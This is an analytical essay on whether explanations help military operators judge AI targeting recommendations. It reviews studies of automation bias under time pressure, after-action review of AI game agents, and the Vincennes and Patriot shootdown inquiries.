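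Sullivan thinks governments are moving in the wrong direction on explainability. NATO's first AI strategy made "Explainability and Traceability" a principle, but the revised one set no goals for explainability. A US-led declaration on military AI, adopted in November 2023, calls for transparent and auditable methods, data and documentation, but doesn't mention explainable models. Meanwhile, AI systems are recommending more targets. Israeli officials credited one system, the Gospel, with increasing the number of targets they could identify in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. One person reviewing 100 targets in a ten-hour day would have six minutes for each, even if none of them was urgent.

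Sullivan's two requirements are very different in practice. A decision-support system could list the information behind the recommendation for the truck in a few words: one camera, no radar, route close to a known launch site. An operator could see at once that the recommendation depends on a single camera. Explaining how the classifier weighed the pixels is harder, because, as Sullivan accepts, people may be unable to understand a neural network's calculation however much mathematics they know. The argument is therefore a good reason to show operators the evidence behind a recommendation, but a much weaker reason to show them a heat map.

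An operator can also verify a target without any explanation by looking at it with other equipment. A second drone with a sharper camera could show the pipes. The classifier's reasons come from the same software that made the mistake, so they don't really give the operator an independent check on the label.

### The case for familiar systems and trained handlers

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that explanations are mainly for the people who design and repair systems. Wood says the soldier who uses a system needs above all to be able to predict what it will do.

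The argument starts from weapons that armies have had for decades, such as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radio emissions typical of radar stations and jammers. A soldier can use one responsibly by knowing when it works and when it doesn't, without being able to explain why it made a particular turn. Most such weapons contain no AI, so explainable AI doesn't apply to them.

More advanced weapons may be opaque, and some will operate without supervision. An explanation is no use during the mission if nobody is there to read it. Wood thinks that giving the commander one before launch would not work either, because nobody knows in advance what the weapon will meet, or from what angle and in what light. A list of everything that might affect its choices would be too long to use, and a shortened list would leave out cases that matter.

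Explanations look most promising for the remaining systems, in which a person supervises or approves each attack. Wood objects that an explanation brief enough for combat will omit the subtle factors behind a decision, while one that includes them may take a computer scientist to understand. A brief explanation can also mislead. In an example Wood borrows, two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog look almost identical, although one shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". An operator who has seen a heat map beside a hundred correct labels may come to treat it as a justification for the label, and then fail to notice when it isn't one.

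Wood suggests that armies should rely instead on familiarity with the system, like that of a handler with a combat assault dog. Nobody can see into the dog's mind, yet a handler who has trained with it for a long time can usually predict what it will do and recognise when it may misbehave. An animal psychologist might explain better why dogs in general act as they do and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood's own dog, Buddy, sniffs in at least six ways, one of which means that he knows there is food nearby and is trying to reach it first. A stranger could learn that this sniffing is faster and more frantic than usual, but would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?" On this view, a sentence of explanation is of little use to someone who doesn't already know how the system normally behaves.

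Wood's last worry is that explainability will become a "check box". A military might decide that a system is safe to field because it provides explanations, and hand it to people with only general training. They could read the explanations but wouldn't know which ones to doubt. Wood doesn't oppose explainable AI and expects it to speed up design and troubleshooting, but fears that explanations will get money and attention that should go to training people with the particular system they will use.

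The comparison with dogs is persuasive about the limits of a written explanation, but it assumes conditions that a targeting system may not provide. A dog handler finds out quickly whether the dog attacked the right person. The operator may never learn that the truck classified as a launcher was carrying pipes, and people can't learn to predict errors that they never discover. Engineers can also replace a classifier overnight without changing anything on the screen, leaving the operator with months of experience of a different classifier. And a dog usually has one handler, while hundreds of operators may use the same classifier, each seeing only a few of its mistakes. A developer who collects those mistakes could warn every operator about trucks carrying pipes, including operators who have never seen that error themselves.

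Sullivan and Wood could both be right. The law may require a commander to understand the basis of a recommendation, and 20 seconds may be too short for anyone to understand it. If both are true, better explanations won't solve the problem. The military would have to give the operator more time, restrict the system to targets that a person can verify some other way, or stop using it for such attacks.

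### What happens when people have to hurry

An explanation might fail simply because nobody reads it. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked seven Dutch health professionals to assign simulated patients during a pandemic to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. Patients grew sicker while they waited. The participants assigned 16 patients alone, then worked with software in three arrangements: it advised them on every patient, divided the patients between itself and the participant, or made all the decisions while the participant watched. The software always offered reasons.

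The participants made little use of the explanations while they were working. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said about the last arrangement. Yet when interviewers later asked whether the explanations were important, everyone they asked said yes. This could easily mislead someone designing a targeting display, because operators who praise an explanation in a debriefing may not have looked at it when they were deciding.

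Many participants also changed their minds when the software disagreed with them. They took its advice to represent what doctors would generally do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best," but the advice was based on the choices of ten people with no medical expertise. Telling participants this might have helped them more than any of the reasons did. The study was qualitative and did not measure accuracy, response times or how often people followed bad advice, so it can't show how much harm this deference would do.

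In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) recruited members of the public online to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle gave the alien's symptoms and a set of rules that led from symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended a medicine and explained it by naming an intermediate symptom, which a careful participant could check against the rules. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

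In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks of puzzles, two of them with a 60-second timer for each puzzle. One group had no help. A second saw the AI's recommendation and explanation at once. A third saw them only after answering, and then had 20 seconds to revise their answer. A fourth had a random mixture. The table shows the results for the timed blocks. Choosing the second-best medicine earned half a point, and by this measure the AI alone would have scored 0.70.

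| Help from the AI | Average score | Time per puzzle | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 41 s | – |
| Shown at once | 0.72 | 39 s | 56% |
| Shown after the person's own answer | 0.75 | 56 s | 42% |
| Random mixture | 0.65 | 44 s | 65% |

People who saw the advice at once scored about as well as the AI would have alone, so they added little. The last column probably overstates how often people accepted advice that was simply wrong, because half of the bad advice was a second-best medicine that would still have worked. The timer's effect was also hard to isolate, because people who had hurried under it kept hurrying after it was removed.

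Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. People who saw the advice immediately followed bad advice more often with a timer than without one. With a timer, they also worked faster and followed bad advice more often than people who answered before seeing the advice. These differences between the two groups disappeared without the timer. Average scores were similar whichever way the advice arrived, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase in overreliance.

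This suggests a simple change to the truck's display: hiding the red box until the operator has said what the vehicle is. The same approach added 17 seconds per puzzle in the first experiment. Naming a vehicle should take less time than working through a page of rules, but even five seconds is a quarter of the operator's time. Swaroop and colleagues also cite evidence that experts may pay less attention to advice once they have worked out an answer, which would be a drawback whenever the classifier is right and the operator is wrong.

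The puzzles can't show what effect the explanations had, because every recommendation came with one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares an AI's prediction alone with predictions accompanied by several kinds of text written by a language model. People relied on the AI more when they had an explanation, and much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong. They were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation, though their overall accuracy did not change meaningfully. This was an exploratory analysis, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance, but it is the result that designers of targeting software should worry about most. The study also started timing responses only once the whole explanation had appeared on the screen, so its response times leave out the seconds an operator would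 lose waiting for the text.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), published in November, is a little more encouraging. It reports that explanations in ordinary language improved what it calls appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice. But the study found no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, since their effect on following the AI did not differ detectably between the two.

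Explanations can increase the number of correct decisions without helping people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. In an invented example, an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right. Without explanations, people follow 56 of the right ones and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Counting the 15 wrong ones they reject, they make 71 correct decisions. Explanations make people more inclined to agree with the AI, so they follow 63 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise to 75, but if the recommendations are to attack vehicles, people also attack the wrong vehicle three more times.

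Research on operators who manage several unmanned vehicles has produced better results. Its subject is usually "transparency", which DST Group, Australia's defence science organisation, defines as an operator's awareness of an autonomous agent's actions, decisions, behaviour and intentions. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) concluded that transparency made operators more effective "without additional costs", whereas in earlier work it had slowed them down. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which draws on two more studies, also found that transparency could improve performance without necessarily increasing workload. Operators' trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the display added information about uncertainty.

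Perhaps these operators benefited, when people reading a language model's explanations did not, because the reasons for a plan are easier to check. If software recommends sending a particular boat because it is nearest, the operator can check this on the map. If a classifier calls a vehicle a launcher because of its "raised launch rails", the operator has only the same blurred video that misled the classifier. This would be consistent with DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, as long as the user can discover the error. But this is a guess, and the studies differ in many other ways.

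The experiment with time limits closest to those in the truck case did not test explanations of individual outputs. Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail. For most aircraft, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested under these conditions or as still undergoing testing.

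Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The corresponding figures for members of the public were about 12% and 11%, which is not a meaningful difference. In the easier rounds, the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may be the reason.

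A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% correctly and the public 52%, about what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who can recognise an aircraft has less reason to change an answer than someone who is guessing. Skill at the task may therefore protect people from bad advice, whatever they know about AI, and this supports Wood's emphasis on training.

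The cadets' response to the testing label shows that trained people can take in a short statement about a system's reliability and act on it quickly. But the experimenters assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, regardless of the label, so an "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets responded sensibly to worthless information, and a military that puts a reassuring label on a poorly tested classifier should expect its best-trained operators to believe the label.

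### What an operator can act on

The experiments give little reason to expect that a sentence explaining why the classifier chose "missile launcher" will lead an operator to reject the label in 20 seconds. Displaying other information might work better, such as how often similar labels are wrong, how old the data are, or where the classifier is known to fail. This information doesn't explain the output, but an operator can use it without understanding the classifier. The examples below are invented.

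| Text on the screen | What the operator could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Raised launch rails" | Look for rails on the load bed | The pipes may look like rails to the operator too |
| "Score 0.91" | Very little | Easily mistaken for a 91% chance of being right |
| "Right on 31 of 50 flatbeds at dusk" | Hold fire or ask for a second sensor | Someone must have tested enough flatbeds at dusk |
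| "Position 40 seconds old" | Check that this is still the same vehicle | The age of one input may hide the age of another |
| "Not tested at dusk" | Hold fire | It appears beside every vehicle all evening, and people stop noticing it |

The line about 31 of 50 flatbeds resembles what van der Waa and colleagues call a minimal confidence explanation. Because reviewing an AI's past decisions takes time and effort, they suggest stating only how many similar cases it got right. An operator needs no technical knowledge to see that 19 errors in 50 is too many. The operator might not learn this from the classifier's actual score, which could be 0.91 for each of those 19 errors.

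Showing the data's age has a similar advantage, because the operator can do something about old data. If the position is 40 seconds old, the truck may have changed places with another vehicle, and a new image could show whether it has. For a building, the relevant age might be that of the database entry listing it as military, which could be years old. The case for showing data age rests more on this reasoning than on experiments, but it is strong, because the operator can't tell from a sharp red box that the information behind it is out of date.

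Operators also need to have practised how to respond to a warning. An operator who sees "Not tested at dusk" with 20 seconds to decide must otherwise work out how much that matters and whether a commander will accept it as a reason for losing a launcher. If the unit has drilled a rule to check with a second sensor or call off the attack, the operator only has to follow it. The rule has to come from people with more time, such as developers who have examined the classifier's errors and commanders who have decided which errors they will tolerate. An explanation that is useless to the operator at dusk may still protect the truck driver, because a developer used it the month before to examine those errors.

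Some warnings shouldn't reach the operator. If tests show that the classifier can't tell pipe trucks from launchers at dusk, the commander can switch off launcher labels at sunset. If the label stays on the screen with a caution beside it, the operator, who has the least time, has to handle the hardest part of the decision and may also be blamed for a mistake.

Information that seems useful still needs testing with people. A targeting display might show separate labels based on camera and radar data, instead of one combined label, so that operators might notice when the two differ. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested a general version of this idea by breaking the AI's advice down by type of input, and found that people who received the breakdown overrode wrong advice less often.

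### How far these tasks resemble an engagement

In most of the tasks, an attentive person could have caught the error. The alien puzzles contained all the information needed to solve them, and on the easier aircraft all three features were at least partly visible. Kahn and colleagues hid one feature completely in the harder rounds, then left those rounds out of their analysis of automation bias because participants could not check the advice. The pipe truck case resembles the harder rounds. If people accept a good deal of bad advice when they can check it, they will probably do no better with a dark shape on a grainy video.

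The advice was also wrong far more often than a military would tolerate. Frequent errors give people a reason to stay alert, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which constantly accurate automation led to more automation bias than automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 200 correct labels in a row will find it hard to doubt the next one. Experiments in which the AI fails every few minutes may therefore understate automation bias.

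The deadlines were also softer. When the timer in the puzzle experiment reached zero, it turned red and began counting into negative numbers, but participants could still answer, whereas an operator whose target has entered a tunnel has lost it. The best performer in each group of puzzle solvers won $3, and the cadets earned a small amount of course credit. The health professionals felt responsible for their simulated patients and rated the realism of the stress at 76 out of 100, but there were only seven of them. The vehicle-management studies are closer to military work in subject. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), for example, participants defended a simulated base with a team of different vehicles. Still, nobody in a simulation has a commander on the radio asking why the launcher is still moving, or an enemy who has disguised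 a launcher as a pipe truck.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for this purpose because it gives equal weight to letting a real launcher escape and killing a truck driver. A study of targeting displays should count these errors separately, since a display could reduce total errors while increasing civilian deaths.

Wood's proposal has been tested even less than real-time explanation. The puzzle sessions took less than 40 minutes and the cadets' survey about 12, so nobody had time to become a handler in Wood's sense. A fair comparison would have trained operators use the same classifier for several weeks, with 20 seconds for each decision. The experimenters would plant rare errors among hundreds of correct labels. Some operators would see only the label, some would also see a reason, and others would see how often the classifier had failed on similar vehicles. Halfway through, the experimenters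 could replace the classifier without telling the operators and measure how long they took to notice.

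## Experiments with after-action review of AI agents

Operators who have no time to read an explanation before a strike may have time afterwards. The first software called "explainable artificial intelligence" was built for this kind of later review. It was part of a training game that the US Army commissioned in the early 2000s, more than a decade before DARPA's programme began, and it let officers question simulated soldiers after a battle.

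### Questioning simulated soldiers

Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, credit the term "explainable AI" to van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), who described the game Full Spectrum Command in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. The player leads a company of about 120 simulated infantry in a town. The software breaks each order into smaller tasks, so "clear the building" becomes separate jobs for the soldiers who surround it and those who search its rooms. With so many steps between order and behaviour, players may not see what their orders did, or may blame the software for their own mistakes.

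A mission produces a log of thousands or tens of thousands of events. Afterwards the player watches a replay, with a timeline that marks events such as deaths and first contact with the enemy. The player can stop the replay anywhere, click on a friendly soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon, covering its mission, progress, organisation, casualties and ammunition. None of the questions is about why the platoon acted as it did. The software had instructions to surround a building before entering it, but no record of the reason.

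Early versions also answered questions about smaller units. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep players' attention on platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine. This probably did little harm in a training game, but investigators of a targeting system may most need the answers that embarrass its developer.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, includes a sample conversation from a later version. A trainee asks an enemy soldier, Gligoric, about his health at 2:26, and he says he is unhurt. At 4:16, Gligoric reports that he has been killed in action. The trainee suspects a fire team led by a Private Evans, goes back to 2:32, and finds Evans outside a room of the post office, shooting at something 125 metres away. The conversation ends without establishing who killed Gligoric.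 Lane and colleagues point out that the trainee has to ask the right soldiers the right questions.

In *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues connected the explanation software to two military simulators but could not get it to answer any "why" question. For example, soldiers threw a grenade into a room before entering because the program listed that step, but the program didn't include the reason for it. Full Spectrum Command also logged events such as shots and new tasks, but not positions at regular intervals, so the software usually couldn't tell where a soldier had been between events. One log showed a task changing four times in 0.002 seconds because the program was filling in the task's details, but a reader could easily conclude that the soldier kept changing his mind. For the other simulator, the researchers watched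 a run and typed in some of the missing records by hand, which nobody can do for a real strike.

Debrief, a system from 1994, had gone further in identifying what caused an agent's actions. It saved the internal states of simulated pilots during a mission. Core and colleagues describe how it then reran a pilot with parts of the saved state changed to find out which parts had produced an action. This early form of counterfactual replay required both the saved states and a pilot that the software could rerun.

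### The Army's review and its adaptation for AI

These tools were meant to fill a gap in the Army's established method of after-action review. According to *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), an Army handbook, soldiers should discover for themselves what happened and work out how to improve. The Army devised the method in the mid-1970s (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, 2021). A leader gathers data during the exercise, then restates its objectives and what the commander intended. The group discusses what happened and why, agrees on a summary, and plans what to change in the next exercise. Dodge and colleagues cite an analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall. The Army still uses the method. *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announced a new guide to it, and *The Training Management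 Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (2026) lists that guide in a series on the fundamentals of Army training.

The review works partly because the soldiers are in the room and can give their reasons. An AI agent can do this only if someone builds a way for it to show its reasons. Researchers at Oregon State University, funded by DARPA, adapted the review for an assessor who knows the subject but not AI and has to judge when to rely on an agent. A facilitator leads the assessor through seven steps, repeating steps 3 to 6 for each decision under review.

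| Step | Question to answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the review work, and what is the situation? |
| 2. Explain the objectives | What is the agent supposed to achieve? |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | What do you think should happen next? |
| 4. Identify what happened | What did the agent actually do? |
| 5. Examine why | Why do you think it did that? |
| 6. Learn from this decision | Would you let the AI decide this for you, and what would you change? |
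| 7. Learn from the whole session | What went well or badly, and what should change next time? |

The assessor sees the agent's own explanation only in step 5, after making a prediction and suggesting a reason. In the puzzle experiments, people under time pressure followed bad advice less often when they answered before seeing it. Answering first takes extra time, but that is no longer a problem in a review.

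### The game, the agent and its explanations

The researchers tested the process on Tug-of-War, a game they built inside the strategy game StarCraft II. Two AI players each have one base in a top lane and one in a bottom lane. In each round they buy buildings that produce three types of troops, each effective against one of the others. The troops then march and fight without further orders. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

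The agent uses three neural networks, which rank possible purchases, predict the next state of the game, and estimate the chance of winning from a given state. For a look one round ahead, its choice comes down to

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \min_b V\big(T(s,a,b)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the agent's purchase and $b$ is the opponent's. $T$ predicts the state that follows, and $V$ estimates the agent's chance of winning from there. The agent picks the purchase with the highest estimated chance of winning against the opponent's strongest reply. In practice it looks two rounds ahead and considers only the most promising purchases, such as its own top 20 at the first step.

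The explanation is a tree diagram of this search. Each branch shows a purchase, the expected reply, the predicted state of the battlefield and the estimated chance of winning. Because the agent uses the search to choose, the diagram represents that part of the process faithfully, which a heat map may not do. It does not show how the networks calculate their numbers, and one participant asked, "Where does the % come from?"

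### From eleven students to a controlled comparison

The first study, *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), involved 11 students who knew strategy games but had taken no AI classes. The students thought aloud as they reviewed eight of the 22 decisions in a game, using tree diagrams on paper. Many said the review questions kept their thinking organised, but others found them repetitive. One student found them unhelpful, having already understood the agent from experience with such games.

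Several students also became sure that the agent had a long-term plan, though the diagram was accurate and showed no such plan. One described "a whole game plan from the beginning", but the agent never looked more than two rounds ahead. The study had no comparison group and did not score whether the students' conclusions were right, so their approval is weak evidence that the process works.

Dodge and colleagues then tested two kinds of explanation on 22 new participants. One group saw the full tree, called the "model-based" explanation. The other saw a "model-free" explanation, which listed the possible purchases with a single value for each and left out the predicted states. Both explanations came from the same agent, so every participant reviewed the same seven decisions. Participants had four minutes to make a prediction, two to study the explanation and four to answer the questions.

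People with the full tree made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, against 20 from the other group. Nine of the 48 reported a fault in the agent's reasoning or a confusing explanation, compared with four of the 20. The content of these reports differed more than the counts. All four model-free reports objected to the agent's strategy, for instance to its leaving money unspent. Some people with the full tree could show that the agent had been wrong about a fact: "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong." (Immortals and marines are two of the troop types.)

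The study was too small for a meaningful statistical comparison. Ten of the 21 participants with usable screen recordings also did no more than scroll and zoom, so they saw only the first view of the explanation. But the difference in content matters for targeting. The 0.91 beside the pipe truck is much like a model-free explanation, because a reviewer can disagree with it but has nothing to check. If the decision-support system had also predicted that the "launcher" would stop at a known launch site, a reviewer could compare that prediction with the vehicle's actual route.

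In the strongest test, *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues assigned 65 people by coin toss to work with or without after-action review. All had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and none had taken an AI class. Everyone watched the same game, which the agent lost, and saw the same tree diagrams for two decisions containing ten known faults. They had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision. Those using the review process had to say what was wrong, why it had happened and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could also label each problem. The others marked and described problems in any order.

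One fault involved the health of a base, which can fall during a game but never rise. The steps below follow a participant's report, with the reasoning between them added.

1. The participant starts on a row of the tree and sees that the agent expects the enemy's bottom base to suffer heavy damage in the next round.
2. Further along, in the state predicted for the round after that, the same base has a full health bar.
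3. No purchase could have caused this, because bases don't heal. The error must therefore be in the agent's prediction, whatever the merits of its strategy.
4. The participant marks the place, labels it "Nexus health" (a nexus is a base) and writes that the bar is "low in the first state and then becomes full".

The participant needed no knowledge of neural networks to do this. A developer could use the report to test the network that predicts the next state. Khanna and colleagues scored the ten faults out of 20 points, with up to one point for marking each fault in the right place and up to one for describing it.

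| Average per person | With the process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of available points (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Points earned per report, as a share of the two available for a fault (precision) | 18% | 12% |

People using the process thus found the equivalent of 2.3 of the ten faults, compared with 0.8 for the others. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. People using the process scored about three times as many points as the others.

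The study does not directly count false reports. Subtracting the faults found from the problems reported leaves about 11 reports per person that identified no new fault with the process, and 5.5 without it, though some of these repeated faults the same person had already found. With the process, a developer would receive more reports of real faults but also about twice as many reports to discard.

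People using the process also spent significantly longer on both decisions. Some of the benefit may come simply from looking for longer, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the questions, the labels or the fixed order. An army that wants faults found may not care which of these helped, unless simply telling people to spend another ten minutes would work just as well.

A more worrying result is that people using the process missed more than three-quarters of the available points, even though the researchers had made the faults easier to find. The researchers had picked the two decisions because they contained faults, and had cut the diagrams from the 20 purchases considered to five, keeping the evidence for every fault. They had also exaggerated nine of the ten faults, because people in pilot sessions rarely found the subtlest ones. Khanna and colleagues attribute the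 low scores partly to the sessions lasting only two hours, but a unit reviewing a week of strikes may have even less time for each decision.

### Finding the decision that lost the game

In practice, the reviewer has to find the two decisions that matter. To help with this, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues built a visual tool, described in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, that starts with the whole game, narrows the search to single decisions, and opens the tree diagram last. They demonstrate it with an imaginary player called Jane.

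Jane sees on a timeline that the agent's bottom base began to lose health quickly at round 13. She goes back and finds that the enemy bought nine marine units for the bottom lane at round 11, although the agent had predicted a single immortal. She expects the agent to respond in the bottom lane, but it buys troops for the top. The tree for round 12 gives most of the agent's options a 98% or 99% chance of winning, so the agent had apparently underestimated the threat. She recommends more training on situations like this one.

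Jane then notices that two purchases at round 13 that differ by one marine have estimated chances of winning of 98.7% and 0.5%. She blames the network that predicts the next state, but she may be wrong, because Khanna and colleagues classed a very similar fault as an error in the network that estimates the chance of winning. A reviewer like Jane can find where the reasoning goes wrong, but a developer still has to run the networks separately to find out which one failed.

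Jane's case is a demonstration by the tool's designers, who report no test with users. According to the tool's web page, XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, it works only with the custom game, though its makers believe the benefits would carry over to other subjects. In AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), two of the Oregon State researchers said they were looking for partners to test the approach further in government, the military, farming, energy and robotics.

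### From a game to a strike

Everyone who reviewed Tug-of-War knew exactly what was on the battlefield, because the agent received a correct count of its troops and the assessor could see the same count. In the truck case, the dispute is about what the camera showed. No rule as firm as "bases don't heal" can prove the label wrong, although a vehicle's later behaviour can come close. If the supposed launcher unloads pipes at a building site, the label was wrong, but the operator's attack destroys the truck before it gets there. A unit that reviews only its strikes will therefore miss much of the best evidence, which comes from vehicles that the classifier labelled as launchers but nobody attacked.

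The game also kept every state and every tree, so none of the assessors had to work around a missing record. The developers of the training simulations ran into that problem repeatedly, even with software whose code they could inspect. An experiment could easily reproduce the problem by deleting part of the log, then counting how many assessors notice the gap and how many invent an explanation to fill it. Some students saw a long-term plan in a two-round search, which suggests that some assessors would invent an explanation.

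Nobody in these studies had a reason to hide anything, either. The researchers trimmed the tree to keep the faults visible. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit could trim it to hide them, and an assessor who saw only the trimmed version could not tell. The opponent in the game also didn't try to corrupt what the agent saw, as a real enemy might.

Dodge and colleagues leave open whether the process is rigorous enough for catastrophic failures that take investigators many hours to examine. They also present it as a way to bring accountability to AI agents and the people who assess them. That claim is too strong, because the assessor decides whether to rely on the agent in future but nobody is held accountable for the game it lost.

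The seven steps also leave out the operator. They cover what the agent did and why, because the agent in Tug-of-War acted alone. In the truck case, a person saw a red box and approved the attack, so reviewers would have to ask what the operator saw and believed, and how the unit had trained the operator to respond. The Army's original review does examine people. A unit that uses a targeting system would need to combine the two methods by going through the classifier's records with the operator present, which none of these experiments tried.

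## Two air-defence errors: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Military investigators have compared systems' records with operators' testimony after shootdowns. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. Neither system used machine learning to recognise targets. The crew of the Vincennes identified aircraft themselves, and Patriot distinguished aircraft from missiles using rules that people had written. The cases are useful because the inquiries finished and the US and British governments published at least part of their findings. They also show which problems with explanation remain when the software's rules are readable.

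### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry that reconstructed the flight in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

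The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the position, speed and altitude of each aircraft but did not identify its type. The captain and senior officers sat in front of four large screens, which showed aircraft and ships as symbols on a map. An operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters to any symbol. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to select the aircraft at a console and read a text panel.

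The crew also used identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which a ship sends a signal and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters were using Mode II code 1100.

The times below are in GMT and the distances in nautical miles.

| Time | Ship's recorded data | What the crew did or reported |
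|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, Mode III code 6760 | An operator classes the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles away | The ship begins radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | An operator reports Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14, and another puts "F-14" on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand in acknowledgement |
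| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, an operator starts to report falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The captain gives the order, and two missiles leave the ship |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet while it was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor. The captain, Will Rogers, had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. For most of that time, he was concentrating on the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the consoles.

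Other information on board was misleading. The identification operator checked the civil flight schedule when the aircraft first appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. One of the large screens showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. Rogers found the aircraft suspicious because it was three or four miles from the centre of the corridor, whereas earlier airliners had kept to the middle.

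### How the crew's account differed from the tapes

The ship's tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off to impact, at about 380 knots near the end, but several of the crew remembered something quite different. One recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots, about a minute before launch. Another said of the same figure, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." Fogarty concluded that one crew member's 7,800 feet was a real reading from 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreckage passed through that altitude.

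The ship's written report that afternoon gave 7,800 feet and descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially announced that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, which the inquiry later contradicted (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). Without the tapes, investigators would have had to choose between the ship's account and that of sailors on a nearby frigate, the Sides, who remembered the aircraft climbing. Some on the Sides had taken it for a commercial flight, and their captain had judged it no threat to their ship.

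Fogarty could give a fairly complete explanation of the false F-14 identification:

1. An operator selected the airliner on a separate IFF device as it left Bandar Abbas.
2. The device listened for replies from a fixed distance and did not follow the selected aircraft. The operator left it set that way for almost 90 seconds.
3. By then the airliner had moved on, but the device was still listening to the area around the airport.
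4. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship.
5. The operator saw Mode II code 1100 and attributed it to the airliner.

Investigators never identified the aircraft that sent the signal. The main Aegis system, which linked each reply to a particular aircraft, never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655.

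The altitude reports were harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose text panel would have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator was already sure an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out distances that others heard as altitudes, or confused the two numbers on the panel. Crowe called this the most puzzling mistake of all and said the inquiry had not satisfactorily resolved it. The tapes could show what was on an operator's panel but not how the operator had understood it.

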